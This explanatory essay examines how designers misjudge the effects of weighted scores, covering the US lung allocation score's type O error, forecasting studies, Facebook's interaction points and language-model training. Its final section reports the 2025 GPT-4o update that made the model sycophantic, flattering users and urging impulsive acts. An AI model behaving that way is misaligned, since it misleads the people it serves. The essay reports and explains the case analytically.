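The committee that designed the American lung allocation score compared several sets of weights in a computer model of past donors and patients before it chose one. A commander can't test her search area this way before she launches. But the model contained a mistake, and for more than six months patients with the most common blood type missed out on lungs because of it.

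### How the score works

The United States began using the lung composite allocation score on 9 March 2023. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks every medically eligible candidate by score, and the candidate at the top gets the first offer. If that candidate's hospital declines, the next candidate on the list gets the offer. The old rules first sorted candidates into groups, such as everyone within 250 nautical miles who had the same blood type as the donor, and ranked people only within each group.

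The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national allocation rules, gives these weights to the parts of the score:

| What earns points | Weight, 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (short expected survival without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that suits few donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
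| Height that suits few donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* explains the arithmetic. Each candidate gets a rating from 0 to 100 per cent on every line. The computer multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. If a candidate can expect to live W of the next 365 days without a transplant, her urgency rating is

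(25^(1 − W/365) − 1) / 24.

This comes to about 14 per cent for someone with 200 expected days, 39 per cent for 100 days and 91 per cent for 10 days, so most of the urgency points go to people close to death. The rating for survival after a transplant is the expected number of days alive in the first five years divided by 1,826, so each additional expected day adds the same amount.

The weights trade one patient's urgency against another's prospects, so medicine can't supply them. OPTN (2020) asked people in the transplant community to compare the goals in pairs, such as urgency against survival after transplant. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* used the rankings from 6,466 offer lists for adult donors in 2018 to estimate how much each factor counted under the existing rules. According to the lung physician Maryam Valapour,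 several rounds of such analysis led to 15 per cent for candidate biology (blood type, antibodies and height) and 20 per cent for patient access (children and past donors). The committee eventually gave patient access 25 per cent. Its members also had a dashboard, shown in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021), on which they could change the weights and see how the order of candidates on a list changed.

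### Rosa and Tom

Two invented candidates illustrate the effect of such changes. Rosa has type O blood, and her hospital is 700 nautical miles from the donor. She can expect to live 200 days of the next year without a transplant and 1,350 days of the five years after one. Tom has type A blood, and his hospital is 100 nautical miles from the donor. His figures are 250 and 1,500 days. The donor's blood is type O, which is compatible with both. Both candidates are adults who have never donated an organ. The table omits their points for height and antibodies, which are equal.

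| Points | Rosa, March 2023 | Tom, March 2023 | Rosa, Sept. 2023 | Tom, Sept. 2023 | Rosa, May 2026 | Tom, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 3.42 | 1.83 | 3.42 | 1.83 | 3.23 | 1.73 |
| Survival afterwards | 18.48 | 20.54 | 18.48 | 20.54 | 17.46 | 19.40 |
| Blood type | 0.46 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.30 | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Distance | 7.90 | 8.84 | 7.90 | 8.84 | 8.25 | 13.20 |
| Total | 30.3 | 31.3 | 34.8 | 31.5 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

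Tom is ahead under the first rules, Rosa under the second and Tom again under the third, although neither has become sicker or moved. The change in September 2023 kept the same weights but gave type O patients a much higher rating for blood type. The change in May 2026 altered the weights and made the points for distance fall faster beyond 400 miles. Being 600 miles closer to the donor used to give Tom an extra 0.9 points and now gives him almost 5.

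Like the housing official with her cutoff, committee members knew exactly how their formula would score any given patient, but they knew much less about the results. They needed the simulation to estimate those, because whether a score leads to a transplant also depends on who else is waiting, which lungs become available and which offers surgeons accept.

### The forecast for blood type O

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data, ran the main simulations in 2021. Its program took candidates and donors from past records, ranked the candidates by a proposed score, and used a statistical model of earlier decisions to predict which offers hospitals would accept. SRTR varied the weight on distance from 10 to 20 and gave urgency either the same weight as later survival or twice as much. In the simulations, the score reduced deaths on the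 waiting list. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that the transplant rate for type O patients also rose in every version the committee considered.

That second result should have looked odd. People with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up half of all donors, but people of any blood type can accept type O lungs. The old rules had generally offered lungs first to people with the donor's blood type, which kept most type O lungs for type O patients. The new score removed that priority and instead gave type O patients less than half a point.

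Blood type had a weight of 5, but hardly any of those points were within reach. The committee had used one steep curve for blood type, antibodies and height,

(100^u − 1) / 99,

where u is the proportion of donors a candidate can't accept. A patient whose antibodies rule out 99 per cent of donors gets a rating of about 95 per cent. Nobody's blood type rules out more than half of donors, so the highest possible rating for blood type was 9 per cent, or 0.455 points. Anyone who read only the list of weights would have thought that blood type counted for about ten times as much as it did.

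The committee considered giving type O patients more points but decided against it because the forecasts suggested that these patients would then get too many transplants at other patients' expense. However, the simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so some of the type O patients who did well in it had received lungs that would be incompatible in real life. The live system screened out incompatible donors, as OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating* notes. The error was only in the forecast, but it harmed patients because the committee had relied on the forecast when it set the points.

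A simple count of the simulated type O patients who received lungs from donors of other blood types would have exposed the mistake, since that number should be practically zero. The mistake had nothing to do with surgeons' unpredictable choices, although one would expect such a simulation to go wrong in modeling those choices.

### Four months to notice, eleven weeks to fix

Because the committee had worried about blood type, it included the number of transplants for each type in its monitoring plan. The first report, in July 2023, showed that transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 in the three months before the new score to 276 in the three months after, while every other blood type gained. Type O patients' share of all lung transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent, although they still made up about half of the people waiting. The share of type O lungs that went to type O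 patients fell from 86.3 to 67.5 per cent.

The drop from 308 to 276 could have been due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the fall in share, which was about four times its standard error.

The estimate of how many transplants type O patients lost depends on the comparison. OPTN estimated about 35 in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team estimated 138 in all, according to Medical Xpress (2024). OPTN's figure is close to the drop of 32 in the raw count. But hospitals were also doing more lung transplants, about 780 in three months, up from 672, judging by the counts and shares. If type O patients had kept their old share, they would have received about 357 transplants in those three months, 81 more than they did.

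After seeing the report, the committee compared eleven ways of awarding the blood-type points. It preferred those based on the proportion of compatible donors, because that proportion changes slowly, whereas points based on how sick type O patients were that summer would soon have needed changing again. The chosen method divides each blood type's u by the highest value, so that type O scores 1, and then applies a gentler curve, (25^u − 1) / 24. Type O patients now got the full 5 points. The public had two weeks to comment instead of the usual 45 days or more. The Board of Directors approved the change on 22 September, according to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), and it took effect on 27 September, 76 days after the date of the monitoring report.

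The correction helped type O patients. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared about 2,800 adult candidates from the six and a half months before the correction with a similar number from the six and a half months after it, adjusting for urgency, height, hospital and other differences. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 47), and the other blood types showed no significant change. Relative to the rate for type A patients before the correction, the type O rate rose from 0.40 to 0.52, so the correction closed only part of the gap. *Proposed scoring system may enhance equity in organ transplantation*, in the Medical Laboratory Observer, reports that Cleveland Clinic researchers later found a 37 per cent lower transplant rate for type O patients than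 for type A patients of similar height and urgency.

Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start, holding the total number of transplants fixed. Type O patients would have received about 58 more, type A patients about 48 fewer and type B patients about 10 fewer. Roughly 105 people would have died or become too sick for a transplant with either set of points, but with the corrected points 4.6 fewer of them would have had type O blood and 4.1 more would have had type A. Someone who looked only at that total of 105 would have concluded that the mistake did no harm. Several of these researchers, including Lyden, work at SRTR, which made the original error. Their estimate of 58 is much lower than Colorado's 138, perhaps partly because they compared the first version of the score with a corrected version that still disadvantaged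 type O patients.

The simulation was wrong about how one group would fare, but its forecast about deaths, the main aggregate effect, has held up. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, finds higher transplant rates and lower waiting-list mortality under the new score, with no loss in short-term survival after the operation.

### A change the experts didn't want

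By October 2025 the committee wanted to help type O patients further, and OPTN (2025) records simulations in which extra weight on blood type left total deaths and travel distances about the same. But the Board was worried about how often the organisations that arrange donations skipped candidates on the list. This was increasingly common, and happened with about 15 per cent of lungs in 2024. The score doesn't decide who gets those lungs, so the weights had less influence than they seemed to have. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, found that the practice was associated with medically complex lungs going to less urgent patients.

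The new score probably contributed to this, because it had spread each list over more hospitals and every hospital gets time to answer. One committee member estimated that working through the first 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours. The federal agency that oversees OPTN wanted the score to favour nearby hospitals more, so that the lists would be easier to follow.

OPTN (2025) summarises the committee's meeting of 17 November 2025. In simulations of the option that eventually won, the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14, lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less, and waiting-list mortality rose slightly, within the margin of error. Members noticed that skipping had already declined without any change to the score. All twelve who voted wanted to leave the weights unchanged and keep monitoring. When the vice chair asked which option they would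 choose if they had to, nine picked the one described above and three abstained.

Three days later the Board adopted it as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN's minutes (2025). The weight on distance rose from 10 to 15, and every other weight, including the one on blood type, shrank by about 6 per cent. The new weights took effect in May 2026 and expire after twelve months unless the Board adopts or replaces them (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, 2025). The committee is due to receive monthly figures broken down by blood type, height, age and other factors.

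This would be harder to catch through monitoring than the type O mistake was. A committee member asked whether OPTN could reverse the policy if harm appeared within two months, and was told it could. But an SRTR representative warned that deaths on the waiting list are rare enough to make real changes hard to see quickly. In the six and a half months after the 2023 correction, 97 adult candidates died or became too sick for a transplant. A new policy that raised that number by a tenth would add about ten, but a count near 100 often varies by ten through chance. The type O problem showed up within three months because it was large and affected transplants, which are common.

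It will also be hard to credit the change with any success. If skipping stays low, that may be because the donation organisations know the agency is watching them.

In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha objects that nobody has modelled the combined effect of the three changes to blood-type priority since March 2023. He also argues that a measure that took six months to implement can't have been an emergency. His first objection seems more serious, because type O patients could be worse off than under the old rules even if each revision may look small compared with the one before. A comparison with the period before March 2023 would show this, and OPTN's monitoring plan includes that period.

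### A liver score that stops counting after five years

Britain has ranked many of its liver patients by a benefit score since 2018. The score is the estimated time a patient would live over the next five years with a particular liver, minus the estimated time she would live without it. Patients with the highest scores come first.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 4.7 of the next five years with a transplant and 3.5 without one, while a 65-year-old would live 4.4 years with it and 2.0 without (these figures are invented). The score is the difference, 1.2 for the younger patient and 2.4 for the older one, so the older patient gets the liver. The younger patient might have gained 30 years from it, but the score ignores everything after the fifth year. Since most patients who get a liver survive the five years, expected survival with a transplant varies little, and the ranking depends mainly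 on who would die soonest without one. Attia and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, modelled the score and found that it favoured older patients over younger ones with similarly severe disease.

The American lung score also stops counting survival after five years. In a comment on the 2026 change, the two directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital complain that predicted long-term survival weighs heavily against older patients with scarred lungs. One can tell very little from the shared five-year limit about whom each score favours, because the scores use survival differently. The lung score awards separate points for survival after a transplant, so a patient who would live only three years loses points however badly she needs the operation. The liver score subtracts expected survival without a transplant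 from expected survival with one, so the same patient can come first if she would otherwise die within months.

The lung case partly supports the view that both sets of designers had imperfect foresight, and that the Americans did better because they noticed sooner and had the power to revise. Simulation predicted the wrong direction for about half of the people on the waiting list, and the committee learned of the error from a routine count within four months. Attia and colleagues published six years after the liver scheme began, though a publication date doesn't show when anybody first noticed the problem.

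But the two problems also differed in kind. The lung committee had said it wanted type O patients to get more transplants, so a table of transplants by blood type was enough to show that it had failed. The liver score would have looked like a success even in a perfect simulation, if judged by years of life gained within the five-year limit. A defender of the score could add that the 30-year-old is more likely to survive until another liver becomes available, and that saving whoever is closest to death is a reasonable aim. Monitoring could show how many younger patients die waiting, but the health service would still have to decide how much their later decades should count.

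The power to revise also does not guarantee improvement. OPTN used it in 2023 to correct a forecast that had proved wrong by its own figures. In 2025 it used the same power against the advice of its lung specialists, who thought the simulations it relied on were too limited.

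## How well designers predict the effects of their own changes

Measuring how often designers get things wrong takes many predictions made before anyone knew the results, so one wrong forecast about lung transplants isn't enough. Some of the best records come from software companies, which constantly test changes on live users. Others come from social scientists, who have started asking people to forecast the results of experiments. Both help estimate the share of predictions that get the direction right, which is p in the expected-steering formula.

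p seems to range from little more than 50 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on who is predicting and how much the options differ.

### Most product ideas fail

In an A/B test, a company randomly splits its users into two groups, shows one group the current product and the other a changed version, and compares the results. Ronny Kohavi, who built Microsoft's experimentation platform, and his colleagues reported that about a third of the ideas they tested improved the metric they were designed to improve, a third made no statistically significant difference, and a third made the metric worse. According to *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013), the success rate was even lower at Microsoft's search engine, which engineers had already optimised.

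Suppose every gain or loss is of size D. A company that launched every idea without a test would gain D a third of the time and lose D a third of the time, so its average gain would be zero. If it tested each idea and kept only the improvements, it would gain an average of D/3 per idea. All of its control would come from the test, as with the housing official who couldn't predict evictions but could count them and restore the old cutoff.

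These figures don't show that designers' foresight is worthless, because companies test only the ideas that somebody thought promising. Imagine a team with 1,000 ideas, of which 100 would help. It picks 150 to test, and 50 of those work. Its success rate is only one in three, but that is more than triple the one in ten it could expect from picking at random. Of the 850 rejected ideas, only 50, or about 6 per cent, would have worked. Companies rarely test the ideas they reject, so their records don't show how good this first selection was.

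Judging designers' foresight from their success rate also requires knowing what they expected beforehand. If an engineer thinks each of her ideas has a one in three chance of working, and tests them all because tests take little effort, then a success rate of one in three means her estimate was exactly right.

Kohavi came closer to measuring this when he offered a shirt to anyone who correctly guessed the outcomes of experiments. Big Think's *Trust Data, Not Instinct* reports that he never had to give one away. The contest may have been very hard, though. In the slides for *Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2016 talk, Kohavi asked his audience to decide four real cases. He had chosen them for their lessons, and they were probably more surprising than most. If a shirt required four correct answers, someone who was right 60 per cent of the time would win only about one time in eight.

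### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a reworded letter, that leaves every option open. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) recounts how early successes led hundreds of organisations to adopt nudges. At scale, the effects were often smaller than people had expected.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. In the journals, the average nudge raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 8.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 33.4 per cent. In the nudge units' trials, it raised take-up by 1.4 points, or 8.0 per cent.

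DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of this gap to selective publication, made worse by the small size of many academic trials. If a nudge adds 2 points and a small trial measures its effect with a standard error of 3, a benefit is statistically significant only when the estimate is about 5.9 points or more. If journals print only significant results, every published estimate of a benefit from such trials will be at least 2.9 times the true effect, even if each trial was analysed correctly.

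DellaVigna and Linos also asked academics and practitioners to predict the results of the government trials. Most expected effects that were too large, but those who ran nudges for a living were almost perfectly calibrated on average. Perhaps they had seen failures that never reached a journal. But this doesn't show that they could tell which letter to send, because someone who predicted 1.4 points for every trial would also be right on average.

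The forecasters who expected too much usually had the direction right, since most nudges do help a little. Their expected steering would be positive by the formula, but D was a fraction of what they predicted. This error matters when a change costs money. If a reminder scheme is worth its cost only when it adds at least 3 points, a designer who expects 8.7 will pay for it even if the true effect is too small to justify the cost.

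### Choosing between 54 gym programmes

Predicting which of several plausible ideas will work best is a hard test of foresight. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, describes an experiment with 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. Thirty scientists from 15 universities, working in small teams, designed 54 four-week digital programmes to get people to exercise more. The experiment measured weekly gym visits for every programme.

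About 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, by between 9 and 27 per cent. The best one offered a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8 per cent produced a change that remained significant and measurable after the four weeks ended. Impartial judges who forecast the results failed to predict which programmes would do best.

The share of successes is higher than Microsoft's, but it isn't a value of p either, because the other 55 per cent didn't necessarily do harm. A statistically insignificant result can hide a small benefit or a small loss. The judges' failure comes closer to measuring p. If their ranking was no better than chance, a gym that followed their advice would have chosen no better programme, on average, than a gym that picked one at random. It might still have increased visits, because many of the 54 programmes worked.

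### When the average forecast is good

Experts did much better in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018). The experiment compared 15 ways of motivating people to do actual work, some with money and some without, and 208 academic experts forecast how well each would do. The average of their forecasts came close to the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts.

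The average of several predictions can be more accurate than almost all of them because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the true effect is 10 and three people guess 6, 9 and 15, they are wrong by 4, 1 and 5, but their average is 10.

DellaVigna and Pope found that experts' academic rank, citations, field and experience with similar experiments did not correlate with the accuracy of their predictions. Experts as a group predicted the size of effects better than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments, which is what matters when choosing one.

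The judges probably did worse with the gym programmes than these experts did with the work experiment partly because the programmes were harder to rank. The work experiment mixed strong incentives with weak ones, and almost anybody can predict that people work harder for more money. The gym programmes all came from scientists who were trying to increase visits, and many had similar effects. This explanation is partly a guess, because the designs differ in several ways.

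Averaging also can't remove an error that everybody shares. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets and counted how many came back to their owners. Economists expected people to return 69 per cent of the wallets without money and 66 per cent of those with $94. People actually returned 39 per cent and 66 per cent respectively. The money increased returns by 27 percentage points, but the economists had expected it to reduce them slightly.

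#### Thirty opinions instead of one

In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis used seven large randomised experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, on subjects from psychotherapy to vaccination. In all, 863 academic experts gave 9,295 forecasts. For each pair of policies tested on the same outcome, Otis checked whether the forecasts picked the one with the larger effect.

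If D is half the difference between the two policies' outcomes, picking the better policy moves the outcome D above the midpoint, and picking the worse one moves it D below. If a designer picks the better policy with probability p, the expected steering is (2p − 1)D.

| Who chooses | Better policy chosen (p) | Share of the gain from perfect foresight (2p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 65% | 30% |
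| Average of 10 experts | 83% | 66% |
| Average of 30 experts | 86% | 72% |
| Average of 30, where the policies clearly differ | 92% | 84% |

An official who asked 30 experts instead of one would more than double her control by this measure. The last row covers pairs whose effects differed at the 10 per cent significance level. In the other pairs, the measured order of the policies may be wrong, so some forecasts counted as mistakes may have been correct.

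The third column is only approximate, because D varies from pair to pair. If experts' mistakes tend to fall on pairs where the difference is small, they capture more of the possible gain than the column shows. The table also doesn't compare either policy with doing nothing. If both were harmful, even a perfect chooser would still do some harm, though less than someone who picked the worse policy.

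Seven experiments are also a small sample. Evans and colleagues gathered 104 papers with forecasts by more than 41,000 people. They report more cautiously that some ways of combining forecasts pick the better policy more often than random guessing would, and they describe performance in certain tasks as weak to moderate.

#### Too optimistic, and too sure

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts from the first 100 projects on a website where researchers post their experiments and ask people to predict the results. It had results for 66 of the projects. The forecasters overestimated the effects on average, though the average forecast was still quite a good guide to the real effect. Academics were more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field didn't help.

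People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. DellaVigna and Pope had found some link between confidence and accuracy in their own experiment, so the relation probably varies with the setting. Estimating a designer's p by asking how sure she is would be unwise.

DellaVigna and Vivalt also identified a group of consistently good forecasters, and they recommend giving those people more weight and shrinking the forecasts towards zero. Suppose experts predict gains of 8 and 4 points for two programmes, and results are usually half of what experts predict. The shrunken forecasts are 4 and 2. If a programme needs a gain of 3 points to pay for itself, the designer now rejects the second one, which she would have accepted on the original forecast. Shrinking doesn't help her choose between the two programmes, because their ranking stays the same.

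*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared scientists' predictions with simple rules and found that the scientists were consistently no better and often worse. They overestimated how well interventions would work and how often other researchers would be able to replicate published findings. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found that markets could predict replications to some extent, but concluded that repeating the study is much more informative.

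### Language models as forecasters

A designer who can't find 30 experts can now ask a language model. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before their experiments and asked for numerical predictions. She used only papers released after each model's knowledge cutoff, and the models couldn't search the web. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers.

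Vivalt measured the errors in standard deviations (SD), which express an effect relative to how much the outcome varies between people. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for always predicting the average effect from the other papers.

These errors look tiny partly because most effects in economics are small. The same results imply that a typical effect was about 0.20 SD and a typical error about 0.15 SD, both measured by root mean square, which gives extra weight to large values. Some of the error comes from chance variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. In the questions where Vivalt could subtract that variation, the figures were about 0.20 and 0.12 SD. The model's predictions were therefore quite informative but far from perfect.

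A median error of 0.053 SD can also be large for a particular decision. If 17.5 per cent of people take up a benefit without any nudge, which is about the average implied by the government trials, 0.053 SD is 2 percentage points, more than the 1.4 points the average government nudge added. Errors are probably smaller for interventions with small effects, but the comparison shows why a model can't simply replace nudge trials.

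The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six models it did so between 74.7 and 82.9 per cent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors. The ranges could therefore be more useful to a designer than the forecasts themselves, because she could focus her testing on the changes with wide ranges.

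None of this gives a value for p. Vivalt reports the size of errors, while p is the share of directions predicted correctly. Few of the effects in her sample were harmful, so a forecaster who always predicted a benefit would usually have been right about the direction. The registered plans were unusually detailed, and models tended to do better on longer ones, so a product manager with a two-line idea may get a worse forecast.

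### What a perfect trial can't reveal

Suppose a company or a health service has run a flawless experiment on a million people to test a change meant to help them quit smoking. Half of those without the change quit, compared with 60 per cent of those with it. The designer doesn't need to forecast the aggregate effect, because she knows it almost exactly. But she still doesn't know what the change does to any one person, or even how many people it harms.

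Each participant belongs to one of four groups. Some people would succeed with or without the change, and some would fail either way. Others succeed only with the change, so it helps them, and others succeed only without it, so it harms them. These two sets of percentages both fit the trial:

| | No one harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 50% | 10% |
| Helped | 10% | 50% |
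| Harmed | 0% | 40% |
| Fail either way | 40% | 0% |

Without the change, the first and third groups succeed, and together they make up 50 per cent in both columns. With the change, the first and second groups succeed, and together they make up 60 per cent in both. The trial establishes that the share helped exceeds the share harmed by 10 points, but the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 40 per cent.

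A larger trial wouldn't show who succeeded because of the change, since nobody sees the same person both with and without it. A woman who succeeded with the change might have succeeded anyway. The change made the difference for one in six of the people who succeeded with it in the first column, and for five in six in the second.

Better data can narrow the range. Suppose half the participants are newcomers and half are experienced. With the change, success rises from 20 to 60 per cent among the experienced and falls from 80 to 60 per cent among newcomers. The overall rates are still 50 and 60 per cent, but now the designer knows that the change harmed at least a fifth of the newcomers. By working through the same four groups for each half, she can calculate that it harmed between 10 and 30 per cent of all participants. She could also stop making the change for newcomers. But within each half,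 she still knows only the average success rates.

Designers can sometimes try both versions on the same person at different times. This works for the colour of a button if the first version has no lasting effect, but a person can't be both evicted and not evicted in the same month. Predictive models don't solve this problem. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained directly on data from past experiments. If each participant received only one version, the data don't show how she would have responded to the other, so the model has to infer her response from those of similar people.

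The difference between the columns matters to a designer who owes each person a duty not to make things worse, though not to one who only wants more people to quit smoking. Even with an excellent trial, the designer who has that duty can't tell which column she is in.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in people's feeds. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would prioritize posts that sparked conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

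A computer can't see whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook gave points to things it could count. The point values became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents. These are the values for early 2018, as KEYT, a Californian television station, and *How Facebook Fills the Feed* report them:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
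| Reaction emoji, such as a heart or an angry face | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Comment, depending on its length | 15 to 30 |

Starting in 2017, Facebook counted a reaction as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression than a like would suggest.

According to KEYT, the company based these weights on experiments in which some posts got a few more likes than usual and others a few more comments. Its analysts then estimated how many more original posts people would write in response to each kind of feedback. The company's announced aim was to bring people closer together, but this evidence was about what makes them post more. The two can differ, since a comment that insults someone may well provoke another post.

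#### What publishers did with it

Later in 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in an email. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reports that he gave the example of a post about things almost all white people are guilty of saying, which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. The company's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti also wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*.

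At the lowest values in the table, the comments on that post were worth 240,000 points and the shares 65,000. A friendly video would have needed 305,000 likes to match it. (Facebook actually ranked posts by predicting how each user would respond, so this is only a rough picture.)

In a 2019 internal report, Facebook's researchers wrote that political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India said the change had forced them to be more negative. According to a separate 2019 report described by Nieman Lab, divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns had become more prominent, and angry reactions dominated many pages.

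Ordinary tests are bad at predicting this kind of adaptation. Suppose Facebook had tried the new points on 1 per cent of its users. BuzzFeed's traffic would hardly have changed, so its editors would have kept writing the same articles. The test would have shown only how users respond to the new ranking while publishers behave as before. Once the new ranking applies to everyone, publishers have a reason to change what they write. If friendly conversation rises by 3 per cent in the test and publishers' adaptation later takes away 5 per cent, the change reduces friendly conversation overall, even though the test accurately measured an increase.

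A company could check how publishers would respond before a full launch by making the change in one whole country and waiting for local publishers to adapt. That would take longer, and international publishers might not adapt to a single market. The company could also ask a few editors what they would do.

#### What Facebook could have known

Nobody could reasonably have predicted that one list about white people would get 16,000 comments, or which parties in which countries would change their tone. These are effects on individual cases, and not foreseeing them is not a serious failing.

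The kind of problem the change would cause was much easier to foresee. Anyone who read the point values could see that an angry face counted as much as a heart, and that the formula rewarded quarrels in the same way as conversations. Publishers had competed for attention on Facebook for years, so it was also predictable that some would post whatever scored well. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* reports that a staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

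Peretti's email also gave Facebook a detailed complaint from one of the affected publishers. In April 2019, the company's own researchers were collecting evidence that something was wrong, according to a report carried by Canal Meio. By then at the latest, Facebook could no longer treat the side effects as a surprise.

Some of the weights later changed. By spring 2020, the predicted spread of posts about health and civic affairs may have counted for less, and by September 2020 a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, as *How Facebook Fills the Feed* records. But cutting the points for anger removed only part of the incentive. Under the 2018 values, which gave 15 points for a comment, a post with 20 likes, 40 angry faces and 30 short comments from people arguing would score 670. It would still score 470 if anger were worth nothing. A pleasant post with 100 likes and 10 comments would score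 250 either way.

Facebook spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had tested several versions of its 2018 algorithm changes before launch and done significant research. He said the goal was unchanged and that Facebook kept refining the formula in response to research and feedback. The company also argued that partisan divisions had a much longer history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

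American politics was already angry before 2018, the parties were describing their own motives, and the leaked documents are an incomplete record, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the anger the new points caused. One also can't put the change into the expected-steering formula, because that would require a measure of meaningful interaction other than the points themselves.

Pusateri's first point is weaker. Tests before the launch may show that the designers took care in 2018, but they don't explain why the main corrections took two years. One reason seems to have been money. Newser, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that Mark Zuckerberg worried that some proposed fixes would make people use Facebook less. That was also a prediction, and it seems to have been wrong for at least one change, since engagement didn't fall when Facebook reduced the value of an angry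 reaction to zero, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*.

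## Language models: training targets and unexpected behaviour

Facebook's engineers could look up how many points an angry face earned a post, even if they misjudged how publishers would respond. People who train large language models also choose weights, but those weights guide a training process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model. The finished model doesn't apply the weights like a points table, and nobody can work out from its internal numbers how it will answer a new question. Developers' ignorance of the mapping from weights to answers is therefore severe.

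Developers set a model's behaviour in three main ways. They can *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a small set of example answers to imitate. They can use reward signals, which score its answers so that training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They can also write down principles and use them to produce the examples or score the answers.

All three define the target only for cases that come up in training. If a company rewards short answers to cooking questions, the model may or may not also become brusque with someone whose mother has just died. The training affects its answers about grief because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. The company has therefore influenced how the model treats bereaved people without having considered them.

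### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update unintentionally made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

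OpenAI rewarded its models for answers that were correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with its written principles, the Model Spec. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

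Suppose someone asks whether to quit her job to sell candles, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer. These scores are invented:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User feedback signal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total if feedback counts for 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Total if feedback counts for 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Training favours frankness at 20 per cent and flattery at 40 per cent. The switch comes at about 29 per cent, so a small change in the weights near that point can reverse what the model learns.

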